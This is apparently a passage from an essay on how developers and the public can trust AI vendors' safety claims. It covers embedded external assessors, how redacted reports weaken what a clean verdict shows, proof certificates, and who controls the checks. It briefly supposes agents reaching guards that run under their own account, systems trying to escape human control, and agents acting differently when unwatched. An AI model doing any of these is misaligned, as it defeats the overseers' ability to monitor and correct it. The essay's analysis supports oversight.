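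Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. Safety researchers said the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. The scope of access matters because of when problems arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development.

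If an assessor can disclose that a vendor has redacted a report, the vendor can still hide what a fault is but cannot make a bad report look clean. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault and the assessor finds the fault 80% of the time. If the assessor can publish everything, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the vendor can secretly delete every fault from the report, all reports look clean and the chance stays at 10%. Now suppose the assessor can disclose redactions, and the vendor redacts every reported fault as well as 30% of the reports that list no fault, to protect trade secrets. The chance of a fault is then about 2% for a report without redactions and about 24% for a redacted one.

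Apollo Research obtained a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Such disclosures show readers what the conclusion of an assessor's report still depends on, roughly as a trust manifest does for a proof.

Assessors also face a worse form of the specification problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) observes that AI companies don't make standard safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An assessor therefore has to decide what to look for as well as whether it is there. Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and heavy redaction makes that judgment more opaque.

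### When moving trust is a gain

A developer gains from moving her trust if the new trusted base is smaller. It is much better to depend on a program that follows the hints in a certificate than on a solver that has to find the proof. But even a small trusted base can cause widespread errors. One wrong line in a specification can spoil every result, and a popular proof checker that accepts a false proof can mislead all its users at once, whereas their solvers might have failed on different problems.

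She also gains if the new base changes less often than the old one. If she can review 100 lines of specification an hour, Philipp's 5,100 lines would take her 51 hours, about the time needed to check a hundred patches at half an hour each. The review is worthwhile if the same specification then serves for thousands of answers, even after the vendor has replaced the model several times. She gains nothing if each patch needs a new specification as long and difficult as the patch itself.

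It also helps if other people can inspect what still has to be trusted. Anyone with a laptop and the right files can recheck Philipp's certificates without permission from Philipp or the agents. Nobody outside the two organisations can repeat METR's assessment of Anthropic from the published material. Readers can only compare the conclusions with the evidence left after redaction and with METR's record in other cases.

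Philipp's system and the embedded assessments both fall short on the same condition, control. Philipp's guards run under the agents' account, and the suggested remedy is to enforce the rules from somewhere the agents cannot reach. The vendors admit assessors voluntarily, negotiate what the assessors may see, and have some say over what they publish. A vendor could presumably decline to renew an agreement with a critical assessor. A comparable remedy would be to have a regulator or a group of large customers choose the assessors and set the terms of their access.

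The developer can meet these conditions for some claims about her agent's work but not others. She can confirm that an invoice total is right with a short specification and a checker that the vendor doesn't control. To learn whether the agent would behave differently when nobody is watching, she needs an assessor to whom the vendor has given access, and she should give that assessor's verdict less weight if she doesn't know what the vendor withheld.
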